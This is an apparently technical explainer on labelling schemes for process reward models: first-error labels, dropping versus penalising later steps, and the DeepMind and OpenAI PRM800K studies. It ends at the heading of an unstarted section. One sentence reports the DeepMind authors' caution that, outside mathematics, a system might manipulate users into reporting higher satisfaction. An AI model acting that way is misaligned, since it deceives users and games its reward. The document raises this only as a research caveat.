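# Turning first-error labels into training signal for process reward models

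## What a first-error label says and what it leaves open

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a written solution, usually to a mathematics problem. The solutions come from large language models, which write out their reasoning step by step when solving hard problems, and one wrong step can invalidate everything after it. Developers use a PRM's scores to pick the best of several solutions, or as rewards when training the model that writes them. The cheaper alternative, an outcome reward model (ORM), learns only from whether the final answer is correct.

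Training a PRM usually requires labels for individual steps. In the best-known human-labelled datasets, annotators read a solution from the top and mark the position of the first mistake, which is the first-error label. The steps after the mistake have no labels, and people who train PRMs have handled these steps in several incompatible ways.

### Steps and labels

A step is a unit of a solution, usually a line or a paragraph, that receives its own score. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of choice. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) trained its solution-writing model to put each step on its own line. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024), which introduces a test set of 3,400 annotated solutions, found that models place paragraph breaks very unevenly, so it used another language model to re-divide every solution into logically complete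 paragraphs.

Zheng and colleagues write the first-error label as a step index, with −1 for a solution that has no error. Their annotators, who had doctoral-level training in mathematics, looked mainly for wrong calculations, invalid inferences, misused concepts and missing conditions or justifications. A solution was kept only if three of up to five annotators agreed on the position, and about 30% of solutions were discarded. Even locating the first error takes some judgement. Among the flawed solutions kept from Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems, the first three annotators had all agreed on only 48%.

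What does this buy over an outcome label, which a program can produce by comparing the final answer with the known one? Lightman and colleagues put it this way: for a correct solution both labels carry the same information, namely that every step is fine, and for a flawed one the first-error label adds the location of the mistake. On a seven-step solution that means eight possible values instead of two. The labels can also contradict each other, because a solution may reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to grade-school problems, and in 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems. (Open models from 2024 and earlier wrote these solutions, so the exact rates say little about current systems.)

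Most PRMs learn from step labels through cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification. The model reads a prefix, meaning the problem together with the solution up to and including a given step, and outputs a score $r$ between 0 and 1. If the label $y$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, the loss on that step is

$$-\big[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\big].$$

For a step with label 1, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30. Over many similar prefixes, the average loss is lowest when $r$ equals the fraction of them labelled 1. A well-trained score therefore estimates the probability that the label is 1, so its meaning depends on what the labeller meant by "correct". This is a problem because the word has more than one meaning.

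### Seven steps, three mistakes

Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, printed a solution that pulls the meanings apart. The problem is to find all values of $x$ that satisfy $x = \sqrt{11-2x} + 4$. The only one is 5. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, went about it like this:

1. $x - 4 = \sqrt{11-2x}$
2. $(x-4)^2 = (\sqrt{11-2x})^2$
3. $x^2 - 8x + 16 = 11 - 2x$
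4. $x^2 - 8x + 5 = 2x$
5. $x^2 - 10x + 5 = 0$
6. $(x-5)(x-1) = 0$
7. The final answer is 5 and 1.

Step 4 contains the first error. Subtracting 11 from both sides should leave $-2x$ on the right, but the minus sign is missing. The algebra in step 5 is correct but starts from this false equation. Step 6 is also wrong, since $(x-5)(x-1)$ expands to $x^2 - 6x + 5$, not $x^2 - 10x + 5$. But $x^2 - 6x + 5 = 0$ is the equation that the correct sign in step 4 would have produced, so the second mistake cancels the first. Step 7 then accepts both roots, although $x = 1$ fails in the original problem, where the right-hand side is 7. Squaring both sides in step 2 was legitimate, but squaring can add false roots, and the roots are never checked.

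The first-error label for this solution is 4. It doesn't record the bad factorisation in step 6 or the missing test in step 7. If the sign in step 4 had been right, correct algebra would have led to the same factorisation, and the same last line would have been the first error, making the label 7. Li and Li chose the example to show that the scores of a cross-entropy PRM fall gradually across the solution, while those of their own model, which learns from a ranking of steps, drop sharply at step 4.

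### Three meanings of "correct"

There are at least three things one could ask about a step:

- **Step validity:** does this step follow from the one before it?
- **Prefix correctness:** is everything up to this point correct?
- **Reachability:** can a correct final answer still come out of this?

| Step | Step validity | Prefix correctness | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | yes | yes | yes |
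| 4 | no | no | only by going back, or by a lucky slip |
| 5 | yes | no | only by going back, or by a lucky slip |
| 6 | no | no | yes: test both roots, keep 5 |
| 7 | debatable | no | no: the answer is already given |

The answers agree on steps 1 to 3, as they do whenever every step so far is valid, because the prefix is then correct and a good enough solver can finish from there. At step 4, validity and prefix correctness both fail, while reachability becomes a matter of degree. After step 4, the columns give different answers. A solver who carries on faithfully from step 5 gets $5 \pm 2\sqrt{5}$, neither of which solves the original problem. A solver who starts from step 6 needs only to substitute both roots into the original equation. Step 7 is debatable because 5 and 1 are the roots of the equation in step 6, but an annotator who counts a missing check as an error would still reject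 the step.

Zheng and colleagues gave this ambiguity as their reason for asking only about the first error. If a step computes $x = 2$ where it should be 3, the later steps may follow every rule of algebra but still use a wrong value. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, adds the opposite case, in which a wrong procedure produces the right numbers. Steps 5 and 6 of the example illustrate these two cases, one in each step.

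One option is to label prefixes instead of steps. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, define a prefix as wrong if it contains any error, so every extension of a wrong prefix is also wrong, and the label can change only once, from correct to incorrect. A first-error label then determines the label of every prefix, and the 4 in the example expands to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. However, step 5 gets the same 0 as the sign error before it, even though step 5 introduces no error of its own. The definition also doesn't suit solutions that later correct their errors, which Jia and colleagues set aside in their main treatment.

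The later steps can also be labeled individually, but this requires a rule for judging them. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as wrong if it relies on the earlier error, and as correct if it either doesn't rely on the error or retracts it, provided the step adds no new mistake. By that rule step 5 is wrong, because it takes the equation in step 4 as its premise. Correctness under this rule differs from step validity, and a first-error label alone cannot determine it.

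### Reachability and rollouts

A computer can estimate reachability without human annotators. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. It measures this by having a language model finish the solution from the prefix eight times and comparing each final answer with the known one. Each completion is called a rollout. A hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise, while a soft label is the share that succeed. Suppose two of eight rollouts from step 6 test both roots and report only 5, the correct answer. The soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1, so the hard label marks step 6 as good in the training data even though the step fails on validity and on prefix correctness.

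Rollout labels can also err in the other direction, since a correct prefix of a solution to a very hard problem gets a 0 if the model that finishes it is too weak to succeed even once. Zheng and colleagues raise similar objections to rollout labels. They argue that the labels depend heavily on the model that generates the solutions, and that models often reach right answers through wrong steps.

Reachability and prefix correctness usually coincide, at least for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Li and Li took 256 solutions, half of them correct and each more than six steps long, and had the model complete them 32 times from every step. The success rate was generally above 0.5 from correct steps and below 0.15 from wrong ones. But even at a success rate of 0.1, the chance that at least one of eight independent rollouts succeeds is about 57%, which is enough to turn many wrong steps into hard labels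 of 1. Li and Li's sorting into correct and wrong steps was also rough, since they counted any prefix from a rejected solution as wrong.

The literature calls both kinds of model PRMs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, distinguishes a PRM, which scores whether the steps are sound, from a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come. But it also counts a model trained on rollout labels as a PRM, as long as the loss uses a label per step. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer will be correct given the prefix. So two PRMs can give step 6 very different scores, and both scores can be accurate for what the developers trained each model to estimate.

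### Two ways to test a PRM

The two common tests of a PRM also favor different meanings of its score. In best-of-N, researchers sample N solutions to a problem, keep the one the PRM scores highest, and check its final answer. The result is the share of problems solved. Only the final answer counts, so a PRM does well if its scores predict whether final answers are correct, regardless of why they do.

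ProcessBench F1 measures how well a model finds the first error. The step scores have to become a prediction, and the usual method takes the first step that falls below a threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5, for instance, and if no step falls below it, the prediction is that the solution is correct. Let $a$ be the accuracy on flawed solutions, where the prediction must hit the exact step, and $b$ the accuracy on fully correct ones. Then

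$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

This harmonic mean is low if either $a$ or $b$ is low. A model that never flags anything has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so it scores 0. A model with $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.9$ scores 0.72.

In the example, the prediction has to be exactly step 4. If step 4 scores below the threshold and steps 1 to 3 score above it, the scores for steps 5 to 7 have no effect on F1. They can still affect best-of-N, which needs a single score for the whole solution and may use later steps to compute it. A design decision about later steps can therefore change best-of-N results while having little effect on F1, except through what the model learns about steps in general.

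### The choices left to the designer

The most immediate choice is what to do with steps 5, 6 and 7. Penalising them means giving each one a negative label, which Li and Li describe as the usual practice in existing datasets. That is right if the score should mean prefix correctness, and wrong about step 5 if it should mean step validity. Dropping them means leaving them out of the loss. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write the standard objective in this form, as the log-probability that the first error falls where the label puts it. If $r_t$ is the score for step $t$, the example contributes

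$$\log r_1 + \log r_2 + \log r_3 + \log(1 - r_4),$$

and nothing else. Training then puts no direct pressure on the scores after an error, which is awkward if the designer later wants to use them.

The loss is a separate decision. Cross-entropy gives every step its own target, 0 or 1. A ranking loss depends only on the differences between scores, so it can require steps 1 to 3 to score well above step 4 without fixing a value for any of them. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists both pointwise and pairwise losses among the standard ways to train a PRM.

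Another choice is how to aggregate the seven step scores into one score for the solution. Existing methods use the minimum, the product or the last step's score, and which of these makes sense depends on what the step scores mean.

Finally, a designer can do without step labels. Implicit PRMs, for example, obtain step rewards from a model trained only on outcome labels. These labels are easy to collect where a program can check answers, but they don't show where a solution went wrong, so the model has to infer this during training. Lightman and colleagues call this the credit-assignment problem, and think that easing it explains why their PRM did much better than their ORM. In the example, an outcome label would mark the whole solution wrong, without separating the three good steps at the start from the sign error that follows them.

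## DeepMind's 2022 study, where every later step is marked incorrect

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language models learn more from feedback on their answers or on their reasoning. The DeepMind researchers used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. To train a PRM, they needed to know which steps of a solution were correct. No program could reliably determine this, so they asked people to identify the first mistake and counted that step and every later one as incorrect.

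Li, Lin and colleagues had applied this rule to automatic labels earlier that year. In *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (2022), they gave a negative label to any step in a wrong-answer solution that had no equivalent in any right-answer solution, and to all the steps after it. Uesato and colleagues replaced this matching with human judgement.

### What the annotators had to find

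Each annotator saw the problem, GSM8K's reference solution and a solution written by the model, and marked the first step with a "major mistake", if there was one. A step counted as a major mistake if the information in it was incorrect or if reaching the correct solution would require undoing it.

The sign error in step 4 of the worked example qualifies on the first ground because the equation is false. The second ground covers steps that state nothing false but commit the solver to a wrong plan. In one of the printed solutions, a bird flies 300 miles south, 36 miles north and 110 miles south again. The model adds all three distances and puts the bird's two homes 446 miles apart, but the correct answer is 374. If the model had first written that it would add the three distances, that line would contain no wrong number, but it would still be the first major mistake because the solver would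 have to abandon it to get 374. The definition therefore tests both whether a step is true and whether the solver can reach the correct answer from it without going back. The index alone doesn't show which test a step failed.

Uesato and colleagues originally asked annotators to write a corrected version of the faulty step as well, but found it hard to explain precisely what they wanted. Some corrections followed the reference solution too closely, even when the model had started on a different, valid approach.

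### From one index to a row of labels

Every step before the first major mistake gets the label 1, and the mistake and everything after it get 0. An ORM in this study also has a target at every step, but the target is simply whether the final answer came out right. For the worked example, whose first error is at step 4 and whose final answer is wrong, the two rows look like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
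|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ORM label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With cross-entropy loss, the PRM row contributes

$$-\big[\log r_1 + \log r_2 + \log r_3 + \log(1-r_4) + \log(1-r_5) + \log(1-r_6) + \log(1-r_7)\big].$$

A designer who drops the later steps, as OpenAI did a year later, keeps only the first four terms.

Uesato and colleagues define the label as whether the steps *so far* are correct (prefix correctness), so step 5 is correctly labelled 0 even though its algebra is fine. Two annotators who agree on where the first error is will therefore agree on all seven labels, and nobody has to decide whether a valid inference from a false equation deserves credit. Jia and colleagues later avoided judging individual steps after an error for much the same reason, as did Gadetsky and colleagues.

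Under this definition, the last step's label is 1 only if the whole solution is correct, so the last score can stand for the solution. While the prefix is correct, a search that picks the next step with the highest PRM score is picking the one most likely to avoid a new mistake. Once the prefix contains an error, every possible next step has the target 0, so the labels don't distinguish a sensible continuation from a silly one. Even a step that goes back and fixes the error gets a 0, which is the objection that *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* raises against methods of this kind.

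### A small dataset on top of a large one

Uesato and colleagues had a limited annotation budget, so they used it on hard problems. They fine-tuned the base model on GSM8K's reference solutions, sampled several answers from it for each training problem, and kept only the problems where the majority answer was wrong. Annotators then saw three sampled solutions per problem, which were still a mix of correct and incorrect.

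Of 91 candidate annotators, 21 passed a qualifying test, and the researchers later discarded the work of four of these because it disagreed too often with that of others. The remaining data had 9,856 step labels across 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. Annotators only had to find the first incorrect step in each solution, which gave about six step labels per solution. When two annotators labeled the same solution, they agreed on the first incorrect step 92% of the time. This figure is slightly inflated because the researchers had used the same duplicates to exclude unreliable annotators.

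1,560 solutions is very little training data for a 70-billion-parameter model. The ORM had 96 sampled solutions for each of about 7,100 training problems, or roughly 680,000 in total, because outcome labels require no human labeling once the answers are known. The researchers therefore started the PRM from the trained ORM's weights and continued training on the step labels with a learning rate twenty times lower. Their comparison of the two models thus measures what a small number of step labels add to a model already trained on many outcome labels, not how step labels compare with outcome labels on their own.

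### Two solutions' difference

In the main test, the fine-tuned model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The reward model scored each solution, and the final answer with the highest total score was selected. The output was the highest-scoring solution with that answer. Uesato and colleagues measured the share of final answers that were wrong and the trace error, which is the share of solutions with at least one wrong step among those with correct final answers.

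| Selection method | Reasoning error (range) | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no reward model | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 22.3% |
| ORM | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
| PRM | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 14.1% |

The ranges reflect disagreement between raters. The low end counts a solution as faulty only if both raters found an error, and the high end counts it if either did. Raters checked 200 right-answer solutions per method, so the gap between 3.5% and 4.4% is about two solutions, far too small to matter given ranges this wide. The final-answer gap is about nine problems out of 1,319. Using any reward model made a big difference, but the step labels made little or possibly no difference.

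The raters disagreed a lot here, though they had agreed well on the training data. Uesato and colleagues think this is because a solution with a wrong answer often contains one clear-cut mistake, whereas faults in a solution with a right answer are more subtle. One solution counted as faulty because of a blank line before the final answer, which the researchers would not have treated as an error.

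Other comparisons in the study are also inconclusive. Final-answer error was 15.9% with the automatic labels of Li and colleagues in place of human ones, so the human labels seem to have helped. On pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder collection that the models had not trained on, the PRM did no better than the majority vote (67.7% error against 67.6%), and the ORM did slightly better than both (65.4%). Preliminary experiments, in which the reward model chose among candidate steps one at a time instead of among finished solutions, give weak evidence in the PRM's favour. This method raised final-answer error by about 1 point with the PRM and 3 points with the ORM, as one would expect if the PRM judges unfinished solutions better. All of these error rates come from a 2022 model on problems that are easy for current ones.

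### Outcome-trained models that track the steps

More surprisingly, the ORM's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time but matched the outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, 77% of the time, on an annotated validation set of 162 solutions and 913 steps. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising correct steps is easier to learn than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the solution's.

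Some of this gap could arise without any checking of steps. The first three lines of the worked example have an outcome label of 0 only because this solution went wrong later, and another solution with the same opening may well have a label of 1. A model given only the opening can't distinguish the two cases. If most solutions that start this way succeed, its most accurate prediction is "correct", which always matches the step label but matches the outcome label only when the solution succeeds. The effect should be weaker on this validation set, though, because the researchers had picked problems that the model usually got wrong.

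A second measurement, taken on the last step, largely avoids the problem. The outcome is already determined by then, and the two kinds of label differ only where a right answer follows from faulty reasoning. The ORM still agreed more with the step labels than with the outcome labels. It also cut reasoning error from 11.4% to 4.4% in the main test, where every solution compared had a right answer, so its scores must have depended on more than the answer. The training results were consistent with this. A model trained directly on final-answer correctness had a reasoning error of 12.4%, which fell to 5.5% when the researchers used an ORM's scores to choose the solutions it learned from.

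Uesato and colleagues warned against generalising from this. In mathematics, wrong steps rarely lead to right answers, so outcome labels contain a lot of information about the steps. In other fields, bad behaviour may help the outcome. Their example is a system that manipulates its users into reporting higher satisfaction.

Later tests stayed within mathematics, and their results were mixed. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) repeated the analysis on two datasets built from MATH and found the same pattern, although it compared the ORM with a PRM's predictions rather than human labels. But the ORM in that study still judged steps rather poorly. On human-labelled steps, split equally between good and bad, it was right 64.3% of the time, compared with 80.4% for the PRM.

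*GLoRe* (Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for the shortfall. An ORM estimates whether the model that wrote its training solutions will succeed, so if that model usually fails at division, the ORM gives a division problem a low score before the first step. On GSM8K, their 13-billion-parameter ORM judged 73% of steps correctly, against 81% for a model trained on rollout labels. On an easier set of word problems, the gap was two points. Rollouts also supplied the test labels, which probably favours the rollout-trained model. DeepMind's 85% therefore seems to reflect a large model and easy problems, and the original caution was justified.

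### Early errors and easy negatives

Marking every later step incorrect yields more labels from the same human effort, seven instead of four in the worked example. It is less clear how much the extra labels help training, and that depends on where the error falls. In a ten-step solution with a mistake at step 2, the rule produces one positive label and nine negative ones. Eight of the nine come after the mistake, so they make up 80% of the terms in a loss that averages over steps. A PRM that detects the mistake at step 2 can easily classify those eight steps correctly.

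The labels after the first error still have some use. If a PRM misses the mistake, the eight later labels also train it to give lower scores, some of them at steps where the consequences are easier to see, such as a negative number of apples. They also teach the model to keep its score low after an error, which it must do if the last score is to stand for the whole solution.

The bigger worry is that a model can do quite well by scoring early steps high and late steps low, with little regard for their content. This works because labels within a solution can only go from 1 to 0, so negatives are concentrated towards the end. Havrilla and colleagues had this problem with their rollout labels and balanced the positives and negatives at each prefix length to prevent it. The same remedy should work for first-error labels. Li and Li also found noise in the later negatives when they used a ranking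 loss to order them.

The rule is still in use where the first error is easy to find. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated artificial word problems padded with irrelevant facts and wrote a parser that locates the first mistake in a model's solution. They give a negative label to the segment containing that mistake and to every later one. In the flawed solution they print, the mistake comes so early that all but the first few of its 19 segments are negative. One of the negative segments is "so F = 2", a value that the problem states outright. Because that segment is correct in itself, its label makes sense only as a judgement on the whole solution up to that point.

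Yang and colleagues used the resulting PRM to guide a search over solution steps. On problems longer than any in training, the share of solutions with every step correct rose by 2.6 to 6.3 percentage points, depending on how they had trained the solver. They didn't train a second PRM with the steps after the first error left out, so it is unclear whether marking those steps incorrect contributed to the gains.

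## OpenAI's PRM800K, where labelling stops at the first error

About six months after the DeepMind study, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated its comparison with a stronger base model (GPT-4), harder problems (MATH) and much more human feedback. They also treated the steps after the first error differently. Annotators stopped labelling at the first wrong step, and the training loss excluded all later steps. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, nearly 50 times as many solutions as DeepMind had. OpenAI released it publicly, and researchers were still training PRMs on it in 2026.

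### Positive, negative and neutral

Annotators labelled steps as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step makes progress towards the solution, a neutral step is correct and reasonable but makes no progress, and a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable. Annotators could also use neutral for doubtful cases, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor idea that is technically valid. They knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution, because Lightman and colleagues didn't want to steer them towards a particular route.

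The documentation of *PRM800K* includes a full record for one problem, which asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The model's solution has 16 steps:

| Steps | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | State the goal and propose factoring both numbers | neutral |
| 3 | $200{,}000 = 2^5 \cdot 10^4 = 2^9 \cdot 5^4$ | negative |
| 4–13 | Factor 20! | none |
| 14 | Explain how to combine the two factorisations | none |
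| 15–16 | Combine them and answer 320,000 | none |

Step 3 is wrong because $2^5 \cdot 10^4$ is 320,000. The correct factorisation of 200,000 is $2^6 \cdot 5^5$, and the correct final answer is 40,000. Steps 4 to 14 are correct and don't use step 3, so the mistake doesn't matter again until step 15.

This record contains no positive label, so the location of the first error depends on how neutral labels are counted. The first error is step 3 if neutral counts as acceptable, but step 1, which merely restates the problem, if it doesn't. Lightman and colleagues put off this choice by training the PRM to predict all three labels. When scoring solutions, they counted neutral as positive, though the alternative gave similar results.

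### Why the annotators stopped

In phase 1, the early annotation process, annotators kept labelling after a bad step, but the solution continued from a replacement, so it never carried an error forward. The model proposed several candidates for each step, and annotators rated them all. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive candidate, or a neutral one if there were no positives. If every candidate was negative, the annotator could write a correct step instead.

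Phase 1 was slow and produced only about 5% of the labels. Lightman and colleagues found that many candidates were repetitive, and that solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps or needed constant human intervention. In phase 2, the model wrote whole solutions in advance and the task ended at the first negative step. Annotators could also rate alternatives to that step. In the example, they rated four. One repeats the wrong factorisation and is negative, and the other three are neutral. Such alternatives are useful for training because they have the same opening and differ only in the last step.

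Lightman and colleagues gave two reasons for supervising only up to the first error. One was to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple. A first-error label already gives more information than an outcome label, and labels on later steps would have added to that advantage. The other was that finding the first error takes a person about as much work as judging the whole solution, if a program can't check the final answer. To judge the solution, the person has to look for a mistake and can stop after finding one.

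The argument about labelling effort applies more to other fields than to MATH, where programs can check most answers automatically. It is also only approximately right. In the example, a reader can reject the answer at a glance, since 320,000 is larger than 200,000 and can't be a factor of it, but identifying step 3 as the first error takes more work.

Later researchers usually defend the rule differently. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, stop at the first error because they consider the correctness of later steps hard to define. Gadetsky and colleagues give the same reason. This is a good reason if the score is meant to measure step validity, but not if it is meant to measure prefix correctness, as in DeepMind's study.

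### Dropping and penalising side by side

Lightman and colleagues' PRM predicts each step's label as a single token after the step's last token, and training maximises the log-probability of the correct label. One pass over a solution gives predictions for all its steps. A designer can exclude the steps after the first error from training by giving those positions no target.

Take the seven-step solution from the first section, whose first error is the sign mistake in step 4. Dropping keeps the loss terms for steps 1 to 4, and penalising adds one for each of steps 5 to 7. Li and Li printed the scores that a cross-entropy PRM gave to this solution, and these show where the training signal would come from:

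| Step | Score | Loss when dropping | Loss when penalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.916 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.882 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.848 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.628 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.584 | – | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.489 | – | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.399 | – | 0.51 |
| Total | | 1.37 | 3.42 |

If the steps after the first error are dropped, the sign error accounts for 72% of the loss. If they are penalised, it accounts for 29%, and the three steps after it account for 60%. Dropping them is probably better for a designer who mainly wants the PRM to find first errors, since it puts most of the loss on the first error.

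The choice of rule also changes the balance of positive and negative labels. Dropping leaves three positives and one negative, while penalising gives three positives and four negatives. The difference is bigger for the 16-step solution, where dropping leaves two positives and one negative, and penalising gives two positives and 14 negatives. In general, if the first error is at step $k$ of $n$, both rules give $k-1$ positives, but dropping gives one negative and penalising gives $n-k+1$.

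A flawed solution contributes only one negative label (apart from any rated alternatives), so a dataset can consist mostly of failed solutions and still have mostly positive labels. In PRM800K, only 14.2% of solutions end correctly, but 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. Penalising the steps after the first error lets a model do well just by scoring late steps low. Dropping those steps should weaken this shortcut, because under OpenAI's rule a late step has a label only if every step before it was acceptable, which makes its position much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

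With so few negatives per solution, it matters which solutions people label. Lightman and colleagues mostly chose "convincing" failures, which were solutions with a wrong final answer that their best PRM at the time scored highly. Barring errors in the automatic grading, the PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these, so the negative labels were likely to be informative. In a simulation with smaller models, they estimated that this selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. They also tried retraining the selecting model between rounds of the simulation, but this was unstable and didn't improve the results.

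### Text that follows an error

The main drawback of dropping the steps after the first error is that the PRM is never trained to score them. In every labelled prefix of a phase 2 solution, all the steps before the last are acceptable. If the PRM later scores step 5 of the worked example, it has to extrapolate, and the training labels don't determine whether the score should reflect the flawed prefix or the step's valid algebra.

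This doesn't affect locating the first error if the PRM detects it. It also does limited damage when the solution's score is the product of the step scores, as in Lightman and colleagues' work. If step 4 scores 0.05, the product can't exceed 0.05, whatever the later steps score. A solution scored by its last step alone could still score high, because the step scores could recover after the error.

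Dropping the later steps also gives up labels that help when a PRM misses the error itself. In the factoring problem, for example, those labels would train the PRM to reject step 16, where the supposed factor is larger than the number it is meant to divide.

Experiments that use the last step's score suggest that the damage depends on where the solutions come from. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K with the later steps dropped, and used it to choose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They found no visible penalty, as this PRM averaged 60.0% across three benchmarks, while eight other PRMs trained on various kinds of labels scored between 60.0% and 60.8%.

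*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports a worse case. Using a PRM trained on a fifth of PRM800K to choose among N solutions raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH problems from 77.4% for a single solution to 80.8%, averaged over several values of N. But on solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 46.0%, so picking a solution at random would have been better. Reasoning models like this one often go back and revise earlier steps, so much of their text would be unlike anything the PRM had labels for. These solutions also differ from the 2023 training data in other ways, though, and the experiment doesn't separate the causes.

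Missing labels also make the problem hard to study. To test scores after an error, the same researchers had to use another language model, Qwen3-32B, to judge about 10,000 pairs of consecutive steps, because public datasets contain so few examples.

A designer who prefers to penalise the steps after the first error can still use most of PRM800K. The phase 2 records keep the full text of each solution, so it is easy to add a negative label to each remaining step. However, the data doesn't include individual judgements of those steps. Someone would have to read steps 4 to 14 of the factoring problem to establish that they are correct.

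### What the labels were worth

In the main experiment, Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems and used each method to choose one. The PRM's choice was correct for 78.2% of problems, the ORM's for 72.4%, and a majority vote for 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. These figures are now of historical interest because *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports 79.2% on the same test set, MATH500, for single solutions from Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

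The PRM and the ORM learned from different solutions, so the gap between them doesn't measure the value of step labels. The ORM trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, more than ten times as many as the PRM. The PRM trained mostly on wrong-answer solutions that looked convincing. Training the ORM on those would have skewed its data heavily toward wrong answers, and adding them to the random sample didn't help. Label quality also differed, because the ORM's labels came from automatic answer checking, which gives a positive label to a solution that reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning.

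Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on a smaller scale, in which the large PRM took the place of the human annotators. The small models had about 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4. For each problem, the researchers sampled between 1 and 200 solutions from a small model, and then trained reward models on exactly the same solutions with three kinds of labels:

- **Process labels from the large PRM.** A step counted as wrong if the large PRM gave the negative label a probability above 20%. The labels stopped at the first such step, as in the human data.
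- **Outcome labels from the large PRM.** A solution counted as correct only if none of its steps crossed the 20% threshold.
- **Outcome labels from answer checking.** A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right.

The threshold is 20% and not 50% because the large PRM leaned slightly towards positive labels. The choice of 20% in particular was arbitrary.

The reward models trained on process labels did best at every dataset size when choosing among 500 solutions. The most informative comparison is with models trained on outcome labels from the large PRM. Both sets of labels come from the same judge and mark the same solutions as flawed, so the advantage of process labels comes from showing where the first error occurs. Models trained on the large PRM's outcome labels also beat those trained on labels from answer checking. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to solutions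 that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues suggest that DeepMind found so little difference because it used a less capable base model, less feedback and easier problems. The small-scale result makes the base model a less likely explanation, because the benefit persisted in much weaker models. My best guess is the difficulty of the problems, but neither study varied these factors one at a time.

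The second experiment is good evidence that knowing the location of the first error helps. But it has no version in which the later steps get negative labels, so it doesn't test whether dropping those steps works better than penalising them.

### Dropping in later work

ActPRM, by Duan and colleagues, uses the same rule with a language model as the annotator. A solution's labels are either all ones, or ones followed by a single zero at the first error, where labelling stops. The worked example becomes 1, 1, 1, 0, and the remaining three steps have no labels. There is no neutral label, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

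ActPRM is designed to reduce annotation. The PRM has many output layers on top of one shared model, and each makes its own prediction. The annotating model, QwQ-32B, labels a solution only if the PRM is uncertain about some step. In the chosen configuration, a step counts as uncertain if the average prediction gives neither "correct" nor "incorrect" more than 95% confidence, or if the predictions have a standard deviation above 0.005. Duan and colleagues apply this test only up to the first step the PRM predicts is wrong, since later steps won't receive labels.

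In the worked example, the test would skip the solution if the PRM were confident about steps 1 to 4, however uncertain it was about steps 5 to 7. This saves money, but if the PRM confidently rejects a correct step 2, the test also ends there, and the annotator never gets to correct the PRM's mistake.

On a pool of 100,000 solutions, ActPRM reached a ProcessBench F1 of 67.3 with half the labels, matching a model trained on all of them. Duan and colleagues then applied it to just over a million solutions, of which it selected 563,030 for labelling, and reached an F1 of 75.0. A similar model that they trained on PRM800K scored 56.0. Both models were trained on labels that stop at the first error, so that can't explain the 19-point difference, which presumably comes from the newer solutions and the different annotator.

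Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, the documentation for an annotation tool, cites PRM800K as its basis. But the tool's default mode still follows DeepMind's rule. One click on the first incorrect step marks that step and all later ones as incorrect, and there is no neutral label. A second mode lets annotators rate each step separately and leave steps unmarked, so that a developer can drop them. To train as OpenAI did on data from the default mode, a developer has to delete every label after the first negative one.

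## Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, where rollouts and a judging model locate the error

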